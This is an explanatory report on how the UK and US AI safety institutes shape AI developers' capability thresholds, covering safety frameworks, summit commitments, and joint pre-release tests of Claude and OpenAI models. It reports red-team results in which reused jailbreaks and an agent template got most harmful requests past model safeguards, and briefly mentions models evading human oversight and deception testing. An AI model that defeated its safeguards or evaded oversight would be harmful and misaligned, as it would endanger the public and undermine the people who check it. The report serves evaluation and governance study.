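# How government AI safety institutes influence developers' capability thresholds without legal powers

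## Developer thresholds and what the two institutes may do in law

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer promises to apply stronger safeguards to a model or hold it back. Developers write their thresholds into safety frameworks, which are published policies that also describe how they will test models and protect them against misuse and theft. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework three months later. Each company chooses its own thresholds and decides for itself when a model has reached one.

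Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test many of these models, often before public release. They work under voluntary agreements with developers. The US body signed the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Neither institute can order a developer to do anything. Any influence they have on a developer's decision comes through persuasion and is hard to trace, because the developer has many other sources of evidence about its own model.

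### Two thresholds and their wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, using classifiers to detect and block such requests, checking who holds an account, and securing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The thresholds cover only severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses that run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

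A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (working attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a user supplies only a general goal. The High threshold is lower and requires only that the model remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI was still applying this wording in September 2026, although it had announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026),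 that it would revise the framework.

Much of this depends on judgement, such as how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened". An outside tester can report that a model broke into a particular simulated network, but OpenAI decides whether that network resembles the targets in the definition.

Anthropic has rewritten its framework more often. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and lists five versions for that year alone, the latest of which, version 3.4, has been in effect since 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had revised this threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons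 by August 2026.

A doubling of pace describes a company's research as a whole more than any one model, and Anthropic treated it that way in November 2026. It told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and the speed of its progress overall. In a system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) dated one day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, and had called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two judgements can both be true. An institute's tests of a single model bear on the judgement in the system card, but hardly at all on the one in the investors' document.

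A threshold call is a developer's decision that a model has, has not or may have reached a threshold. Calls can be firm or precautionary. In a precautionary call, the developer treats the model as over the threshold because it cannot rule out that it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on how the company meets Californian and European law, explains that OpenAI has made precautionary calls "even in the absence of direct evidence" of a crossing.

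Developers make precautionary decisions about thresholds because their tests are limited. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better methods. Its automated tests also measure the real danger only indirectly, so a low score can help to rule out a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. Once a model scores too high for these tests to rule out a threshold, its developer may be unable to show whether the model has reached it, and must choose between the risk of overestimating the model's abilities and the risk of underestimating them.

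### From the first test to the release

OpenAI has published in some detail how it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It starts by running its own automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment. Each evaluation has a score, set in advance, that indicates a possible crossing. Testers use the strongest settings available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report. An institute can affect this stage only indirectly, by publishing test methods or advising on which dangers to measure. OpenAI says it takes feedback from the US government, among others, into account where appropriate when it assesses risks.

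Any outside tests come next. If OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it promises to work with third parties on independent capability tests, but only "when available and feasible". In its newer governance framework, it says only that it "may" seek outside input. Even so, outside testing is the main point at which an institute's findings can enter the process. The first models OpenAI released under the 2025 framework were o3 and o4-mini, and both institutes had early access to them, according to OpenAI's system card. CAISI, then still under its original name, tested cyber and biological capabilities. AISI tested those too, along with chemical capabilities, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards.

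The evidence then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, which may involve outside evaluators. The framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so no single score binds the group. The group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on that evidence, and an institute could contribute here, but only if invited.

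This process ends in a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and may do so without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Neither institute has a seat or a vote at this stage.

If OpenAI classifies a model as High or Critical, its staff prepare a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, the measures against each kind of harm, how well those measures work, and the remaining risk. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. At this point, an institute that has tested the safeguards can show that one of them fails, for example by using a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful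 requests. This gives engineers a specific flaw to fix. A finding about the model's abilities is harder to act on, because people disagree about what the threshold means.

A developer can release a model to everyone, reserve its strongest abilities for vetted users, or widen access in stages. An institute can keep testing the model after release, and OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working.

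In practice these steps overlap. In early August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this precautionary finding on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on later tests of the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made this a firm finding, citing benchmark scores and expert-led assessments in which Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI also judged its new safeguards sufficient for release, and at first restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It released Astra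 on 3 September, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The company held back some of its training and continued other work under tighter controls. Under the framework, OpenAI itself judges whether these steps were enough.

### Two institutes without regulatory powers

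The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the change, the institute describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are, and its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world.

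The American institute dates from the same month. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency of the Department of Commerce, and it started as the US AI Safety Institute with a budget of $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick wanted more attention to the potential of commercial AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), while the centre continued to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change described in Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to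 ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). "CAISI" here means the body under all three names.

Neither institute is a regulator. CAISI's remit, as set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may endanger national security. It also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. AISI says it does not act as a certifier, and it considers the science too immature for an outside test to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

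Some laws do affect developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that legislators used the companies' frameworks as a foundation for such laws. But Californian and European authorities enforce these laws, which give AISI and CAISI no power over a developer's decision about whether a model has reached a threshold.

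It follows that neither institute can compel a developer to do any of these things:

- Give access to a model. The developer decides whether an institute tests it, and whether the testers see an early version or the one that the public will use.
- Allow enough time. AISI has planned on one to two weeks for its lightest round of automated tests, including checks and reporting, and on several weeks for the deepest tests with human experts. The developer sets the release date.
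- Supply a reduced-refusal model, a version trained to refuse less. Without one, testers may end up measuring the model's reluctance when they want to measure its ability.
- Share internal results. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, a subset of its own results for o3 and o4-mini. An institute can ask for as much or more.
- Publish. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it discloses, to protect safety or its intellectual property, and a developer need not explain what weight it gave to an institute's findings.
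- Change a threshold call. If an institute believes that a model is over a threshold and the developer disagrees, the developer's view stands.
- Add safeguards, or repair those that the institute has broken.
- Delay a release until the tests are complete or the repairs are in place.

### The means they do have

An institute can always report its findings to the developer privately before release, while there is still time to act on them. AISI calls this being a "constructive partner" and gives the example of a developer that improves its safeguards after feedback on specific attacks. When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it similarly spoke of "driving voluntary product improvements", in a statement that MeriTalk quoted. It also said it had done more than 40 evaluations to date, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Both institutes describe their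 effect on developers mainly in terms of better products and safeguards, and neither claims to make the decisions about thresholds.

Test methods spread further than any single finding because developers can adopt them for their own use. AISI built Inspect, an open-source software framework for running evaluations. According to NIST, CAISI is consulting until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help an AI system gives a person attempting a task. More ambitiously, AISI began work on its own capability thresholds and aimed to define in advance which test results would cross them. Developers that adopted such thresholds would have less room for judgement than the wording of their current thresholds allows.

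Publishing assessments influences developers through their reputations. CAISI has published assessments of several open-weight Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. When an institute publishes results on a British or American developer's model, outsiders can compare them with the developer's own conclusions, and any difference needs explaining.

Governments know things about some dangers that companies cannot. OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and AISI argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into their tests. CAISI can draw on the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and on the intelligence agencies, and the Department of Commerce lists joint work with them among CAISI's tasks. But CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, and the National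 Security Agency is responsible for the classified cyber threshold that the US government created in June 2026 under Executive Order 14409.

Government purchasing gives CAISI modest commercial leverage. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, CAISI supports the evaluation of AI models during procurement. A developer whose model performs poorly might lose sales, but the buyer decides whether to purchase it.

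Legislators may replace voluntary testing with something stronger. A text from the House Science Committee (June 2026) would establish a centre for AI within NIST by statute, and later proposals would give government the power to block a model. A developer that wants to avoid such laws has a reason to show that the voluntary arrangement works. It is almost impossible for outsiders to measure how much this affects any particular decision.

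### What counts as influence

An institute's findings can change the wording of a threshold, the developer's judgment of whether a model has crossed it, the model's safeguards, or the terms of its release. Influence over one of these implies little about influence over the others. For example, a developer may fix every jailbreak that AISI reports without reconsidering whether the model has crossed a threshold. It may also restrict access for a few weeks without changing that judgment or the safeguards.

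The evidence that an institute caused a change also varies in quality. The most direct evidence is a developer's own statement that an institute's finding led it to act, though a company has an interest in appearing responsive, and a phrase such as "informed our assessment" commits it to very little. A documented change after a specific finding can be as good or better, as when AISI reports a flaw, the developer alters the safeguard, and AISI tests again and finds the flaw gone. Timing alone is much weaker evidence, because a developer that tightens a safeguard a week after an institute's test may have planned the work months before. In many cases there is no evidence at all. The institute may still have had an effect, since private advice leaves no public trace unless one side reveals it, but there is no ground for crediting the institute.

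Even when the timing fits and the finding is plausible, other explanations remain possible. For example, the developer's own tests may have shown the same thing. OpenAI based its first judgment about Astra on internal evaluations and expert assessments, and said that government testing would come later. If an institute had then reported alarming cyber abilities in the model, its report would have agreed with OpenAI's existing position.

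Other outside testers may have supplied the evidence. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI received findings from both institutes, and also from METR on autonomy, Apollo Research on deception and the security company Pattern Labs on cyberattack. Pattern Labs found that o3 solved none of its four hard challenges and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached High in any area. If the institutes' cyber tests had similar results, they may have added confidence to that decision, but nobody outside OpenAI can say that they changed it.

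Once a developer has decided, as a precaution, to treat a model as over a threshold, an institute's finding of dangerous ability can do little to change that decision. The finding may strengthen the case for it, as later evidence did with Astra, or it may affect the safeguards and the terms of release. An institute's influence is easier to judge when the developer had placed a model below a threshold and the institute found reason to doubt that.

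## 2023 and 2024, from promised access to the first joint tests

Anthropic and OpenAI placed every model they released in 2024 below the thresholds that would have required stronger safeguards. An institute with good access might have shown that one of these classifications was wrong. But institutes gained access slowly, and few of the terms were public.

### The promise at Bletchley

The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Five days before the summit opened, it issued a guide to what such policies might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The guide sets out nine practices, including securing model weights, reporting vulnerabilities and labelling AI-generated material. Officials called it a "potential menu" and did not require anyone to follow it.

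Under one of the nine practices, developers should define thresholds so precisely that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met one. They should consult outsiders, including government authorities, when setting them. When a model meets a threshold, they should tell the authorities which safeguards they propose, and report again before release once they have assessed the remaining risk. According to the guide, no fixed set of tests could yet detect every risk reliably, so developers may also need to weigh expert forecasts and unexpected observations. Observers weighing such evidence may well disagree on whether a model has met a threshold.

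It recommended that developers give outside testers enough time, versions of the model without safety measures, and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks). Developers would also share their internal metrics and let testers discuss their results, with some restrictions. An institute with all of this could have formed its own view of whether a model had reached a threshold.

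The summit itself produced a much weaker text. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models before and after deployment. Governments acknowledged that they had a growing role in making sure outside evaluations take place, mainly for models developed in their own countries. No company committed to provide a particular model by a particular date, or to act on a government's findings.

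The British government described the outcome in much stronger terms than the text agreed at the summit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety, and "that must change". He announced a "landmark agreement" to test models "before they are released", and welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access". In a press release, the government described a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. People later judged the companies against these statements.

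### Access in the first year

Six months later, in May, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and that the leading companies had shown "real engagement" with such testing. He named neither the model nor its developer. The results AISI published that month were for models already on the market, and even basic jailbreaks got past their safeguards.

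In April 2024, however, Politico reported that several leading developers had still not given AISI access to their models before release. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can discuss access for months without granting it. The Bletchley text set no deadline for the discussions.

Anthropic gave AISI a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and AISI shared its results with CAISI. A forum post from that month, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argues that this access was probably as shallow as possible. Anthropic's documentation described its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal, and the post reasons that the company would have mentioned any deeper access. That inference relies on what the documentation leaves out, but the worry behind it is sound, since a tester with shallow access is more likely to underestimate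 a model.

By its first anniversary in November 2024, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models. It named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced systems. It did not say how many of the 16 models it had tested before release, and it also regularly tested public models. Access had improved since the spring, at least at these three companies.

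### Who has a say in thresholds

The next set of promises dealt with thresholds directly. On 21 May 2024, at the opening of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, planned for France in early 2025. The framework would state the thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless the company mitigates them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

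Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), companies should define these thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" lets each company decide when to consult its government. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, and none of the 16 was headquartered in Britain. Google DeepMind works from London, but its parent company is Californian. AISI could therefore claim a say in thresholds only as another "trusted actor". Anthropic and OpenAI had the United States government as their home government, which made CAISI the more obvious body for them to consult.

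The Seoul commitments are less demanding than the British guide published seven months earlier. Under the guide, a developer would tell the authorities whenever a model met a threshold. The commitments do not include this step, although companies should share with trusted actors any details they cannot publish. Companies should also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments. And they should explain how, "if at all", governments and others take part in assessing risks and judging whether a framework is adequate, so a company that had involved no one could meet this commitment by saying so.

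There is little sign that any government helped set a threshold in the frameworks that followed. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first thresholds before the Seoul promise. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to recording government input. It mentions feedback from the US government but does not attribute the wording of High or Critical to any government. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares three developers' policies, reports that all three intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. Such oversight would check whether a company follows its policy, and might help with evaluations, but it would not let outsiders help set the thresholds.

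Governments may have given advice in private, although under the Seoul text companies are asked to explain how they set their thresholds. In 2025 and 2026, some developers missed promised tests and rewrote thresholds on their own.

At Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop their own shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Their examples were models that help people acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. In November 2024, UK AISI was still working with companies, academics and other governments to "flesh out specific thresholds". The two institutes had no agreed public standard for judging the results when they first tested models together.

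### The American agreements of August 2024

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it a firmer basis for testing than the summit texts had given AISI. NIST announced on 29 August 2024 that CAISI would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release. CAISI and the companies would also research how to evaluate and reduce risks, and CAISI planned to work with AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

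NIST did not publish the agreements. Its announcement did not specify how long before release access would begin, how long it would last, or whether CAISI would receive a reduced-refusal model. It also did not specify who could veto publication of a result or what would happen if CAISI and a developer disagreed. According to the later test reports, the institutes had a "limited period" with each model, gave the developer their initial findings before release, and expected their agreements to allow more extensive tests afterwards. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with both companies in 2026.

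AISI has written more openly about confidentiality. It gives each company and each pre-release test a code name, and it limits information to named groups of staff who need it. AISI also has its own information to protect. It wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, and to share enough detail for them to trust its results without revealing its full methods. A developer that could see the test questions might train a model on them, even by accident, which would make later scores unreliable.

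### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. CAISI and AISI, then called US AISI and UK AISI, published their findings four weeks later, on 19 November. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time they had shared results from parallel tests of a model before its release. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared the upgraded model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

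Most of the cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system or solve a puzzle to find a hidden string of text. CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. It gave each model ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which had been kept private to reduce the risk that models had seen the answers in training. Its experts graded the challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. Most were at the level of a technical non-expert or an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience, and none required the skills of a state-backed attacker.

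The upgraded model solved 13 of the 40 Cybench challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. On AISI's set, it did slightly better than its predecessor but failed every challenge at the level of an experienced practitioner or above. AISI's staff then gave it hints on some of the tasks it had failed. In one, it consistently found two of the three flaws it needed but showed no sign of being able to exploit the hardest, which involved cryptography.

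In biology, CAISI tested the model with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. The model scored well below human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about level with them on data tables. On DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts once CAISI gave it software tools. None of the questions covered knowledge of biological weapons, which is the subject of the thresholds. AISI chose not to publish its own biology findings.

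The tests of safeguards produced the clearest result. AISI reused, unchanged, a jailbreak it had developed against the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new model complied with 78% of harmful requests from a public test set on the first attempt and 98% within five. It answered difficult science questions about as accurately with the jailbreak as without it. A simple template aimed at agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, raised compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%. CAISI also found that variants of public jailbreaks defeated the safeguards for most harmful requests. AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting harmful answers, and both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

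### The joint test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published a second joint report that month. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered cyberattack, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards this time. They added the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the comparison models.

The table sets out the main scores from both exercises. In each pair, the second figure is that of the best comparison model.

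| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 public challenges | CAISI | 32.5% against 35% | 45% against 35% |
| Cyber challenges, non-expert level | AISI | 90% against 82% | 79% against 90% |
| Cyber challenges, apprentice level | AISI | 36% against 29% | 36% or 46% against 46% |
| Improving machine learning models | CAISI | 57% against 48% | 48% against 49% |
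| Software engineering | AISI | 66% against 64% | 50% against 67% |
| General reasoning | AISI | 47% against 35% | 57% against 58% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the institutes changed some of their methods between the exercises. The upgraded Claude model scored 36% on AISI's apprentice-level challenges in October and 46% when it was tested as a comparison for o1. The score for o1 on those challenges is also uncertain, because the report's summary gives 46% and its results section gives 36%. Many of the other differences are small compared with the margins of error.

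The most notable result for o1 was on Cybench, where it solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved and three more, all in cryptography. But it solved none of the challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, and AISI's tests showed no similar advance over earlier models. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed transcripts of the Cybench attempts.

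In biology, o1 was weaker than human experts on most of CAISI's questions. It matched them on cloning when CAISI gave it tools and took its most common answer over 20 attempts. It did worse when CAISI removed the multiple-choice options from some of the sequence questions, which suggests the options had been helping it. CAISI was uncertain how these scores translated into real-world risk.

Problems with the test version make the low scores hard to interpret. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its output. They adapted their own software to help it recover, and warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher. AISI also said it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's cyberattack abilities, which a developer needs to know to decide whether a model is safely below a threshold.

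### What Anthropic and OpenAI decided

Anthropic decided that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not need the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of its Responsible Scaling Policy that includes stronger defences against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports that the model performed better in every risk area the company tested, but showed no ability that called for ASL-3. The addendum bases this conclusion on Anthropic's own tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and software engineering. It names both institutes and METR as outside testers but gives none of the institutes' findings.

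OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) rates the model Medium overall, with Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI's framework at the time had four levels, from Low to Critical, and allowed the company to release models that scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The system card mentions the institutes' evaluations in one sentence, as "not included in this report". Both companies introduced the institutes' work as part of "our continued effort to partner with external experts". The shared phrase may mean the parties had agreed on how to describe the tests, though none has said so.

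The institutes' capability findings gave no strong reason to think that either developer had placed its model too low. The upgraded Claude model scored close to models already on the market, and o1 did clearly better than them on only one set of hacking challenges. The developers' own tests had supported the same conclusion. Staff at both companies received the institutes' findings before release and may have been reassured by them, but there is no public evidence that the findings changed either threshold decision.

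The jailbreak findings could have made more of a difference, because they exposed a specific weakness that Anthropic's own figures did not capture. Anthropic had reported that overall rates of harmful output were similar to the previous model's or slightly better, while the institutes measured what happened when someone tried hard to get round the refusals. The addendum records no repair in response. Under Anthropic's policy, safeguards have to withstand determined misuse only once a model reaches the ASL-3 threshold, so the developer's decision about the threshold also determines how much a broken safeguard matters. Anthropic had placed this model below the threshold, and could therefore accept the institutes' finding in full and still release the model on schedule.

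The institutes also limited their own role. Both reports tell readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. Neither report names a score that would have put a model over one of its developer's thresholds, so the developer had no institute verdict to accept or reject.

Neither institute could insist on a finished version of o1, make Anthropic repair its safeguards before release, or require OpenAI to include the results in its system card. They could publish afterwards, and the Claude report plainly described the safeguards' failure, but it appeared four weeks after the model went on sale.

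### Dependence on the developers

Critics argued during 2024 that voluntary testing left the institutes dependent on the companies they were supposed to check. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, said companies could decide which models AISI saw, when it saw them and how deeply it could examine them, and that AISI had no power to act if it found a danger. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted testing to be part of a system of regulation, with legal powers to obtain access and to keep unsafe products off the market. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said in the UK government's announcement that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

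The joint tests bear out much of this criticism. AISI ran short of time with o1 and had to work with a faulty early version. Institutes also have a reason to soften their public conclusions, since a developer they embarrass may refuse their next request for access, and such softening would be harder to observe. The Claude report is some evidence against this, since its findings must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, although the institutes were careful to add that rival models had the same weakness.

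UK AISI replied in part that critics expected the wrong thing of it. Its tests were meant to show governments what risks were emerging, so that ministers could decide "if, when and how to intervene". AISI wrote in November 2024 that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that companies remained responsible for the safety of their models. On this view, a test can succeed even if the developer changes nothing, as long as the government learns something it can use. The argument has some force, but it depends on the government being able to intervene, and Britain had given itself no specific power to stop the release of a model.

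The AI Security Institute (AISI) largely agreed with its critics about access. It said that high-quality testing required a version of the model that refused fewer requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, permission to fine-tune, and the developer's own results for calibration. It also needed enough time to report back before release. To gain time, it was considering doing most of its testing on earlier models that closely resembled the one due for release, but it did not yet know how to establish that two models were similar enough.

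The British government planned to put UK AISI on a statutory footing. The institute called this a "critical step towards giving us the power and independence required" to make AI safer over the long term, but two years later it still could not compel a developer to hand over a model.

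## 2025, the first models treated as over a biological weapons threshold

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, all with safeguards designed for models that could help an amateur obtain a biological weapon. Each time, the company said it had no proof that the model had this ability and was acting as a precaution. Both institutes had early access to all three models.

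These decisions made jailbreaks matter more than they had in 2024, when both companies placed all their new models below such thresholds. Once a company treated a model as over the threshold, its own framework required it to deal with a working jailbreak.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

A model crossed Anthropic's threshold if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that crossed the threshold, and also for any model that Anthropic had not yet established was far enough below it.

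Anthropic chose the safeguards before it knew how Opus 4 would score. Its previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for weapons work. After that model's launch, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to give its next top model stronger protections whether or not tests had shown a need for them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were needed and to start improving them early.

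The tests of Opus 4 then gave Anthropic a reason under its policy to do what it had already planned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and its most detailed evidence comes from an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

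The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Opus 4 multiplied the average score by about 2.5 and Sonnet 4 by 1.7, compared with 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All participants still ran into critical failures.

Anthropic's threat analysis treated a fivefold uplift as a significant additional risk and an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below both figures, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the threshold. That caution was reasonable, because the groups were so small that the trial could hardly have settled the question. The scores for the control group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of 13 percentage points, and taking both margins at their extremes gives an uplift of anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times.

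Other tests had mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic would have ruled out the threshold if the model scored below 50%, and it treated a score above 80% as a sign that the model had crossed it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. A set of virology questions was no longer informative because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the average expert on it. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned Opus 4 for three days and saw substantially more risk in some parts of the acquisition process, but they also saw errors that would have stopped many attackers.

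Most of these were "rule-out" tests, meant to show that a model is safely below a threshold. "Rule-in" tests, which show that a model has crossed one, are harder to run and usually need human trials. Opus 4 did too well for Anthropic to rule out that it had crossed the threshold, but the company had no firm evidence that it had. Anthropic kept evaluating the model after release and said it might return to the lower standard.

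The system card describes a small role for the institutes in this decision. Anthropic reports that AISI and CAISI (then still called the US AI Safety Institute) jointly tested Opus 4 before deployment and independently assessed its CBRN, cyber and autonomous abilities. It does not date the tests, specify which version of the model the institutes had, or give their results. Anthropic also says it will give them a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report, which would let them check the company's reasoning. The future tense suggests that the copy would reach them after the decision.

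The two institutes may have influenced Anthropic more on chemical weapons than on biological ones, though there is no sign that their chemical findings affected its precautionary call. Anthropic preferred to concentrate on biology and ran no chemical tests of its own, so it had no internal results to compare with the institutes' analysis, which it said informed its views. It based the call on the biological evidence, and at first its new classifiers blocked only material related to biological weapons.

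Some of Anthropic's outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic cited this as a reason for caution but did not name the testers. They were probably not the institutes, because the system card lists red-teaming partners separately from "pre-deployment evaluation partners". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision to activate ASL-3. Neither institute appears in the company's explanation of that decision or in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

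Anthropic placed Sonnet 4 below the threshold, so an institute's finding could have made more difference for that model. But the company says the joint tests were of Opus 4.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

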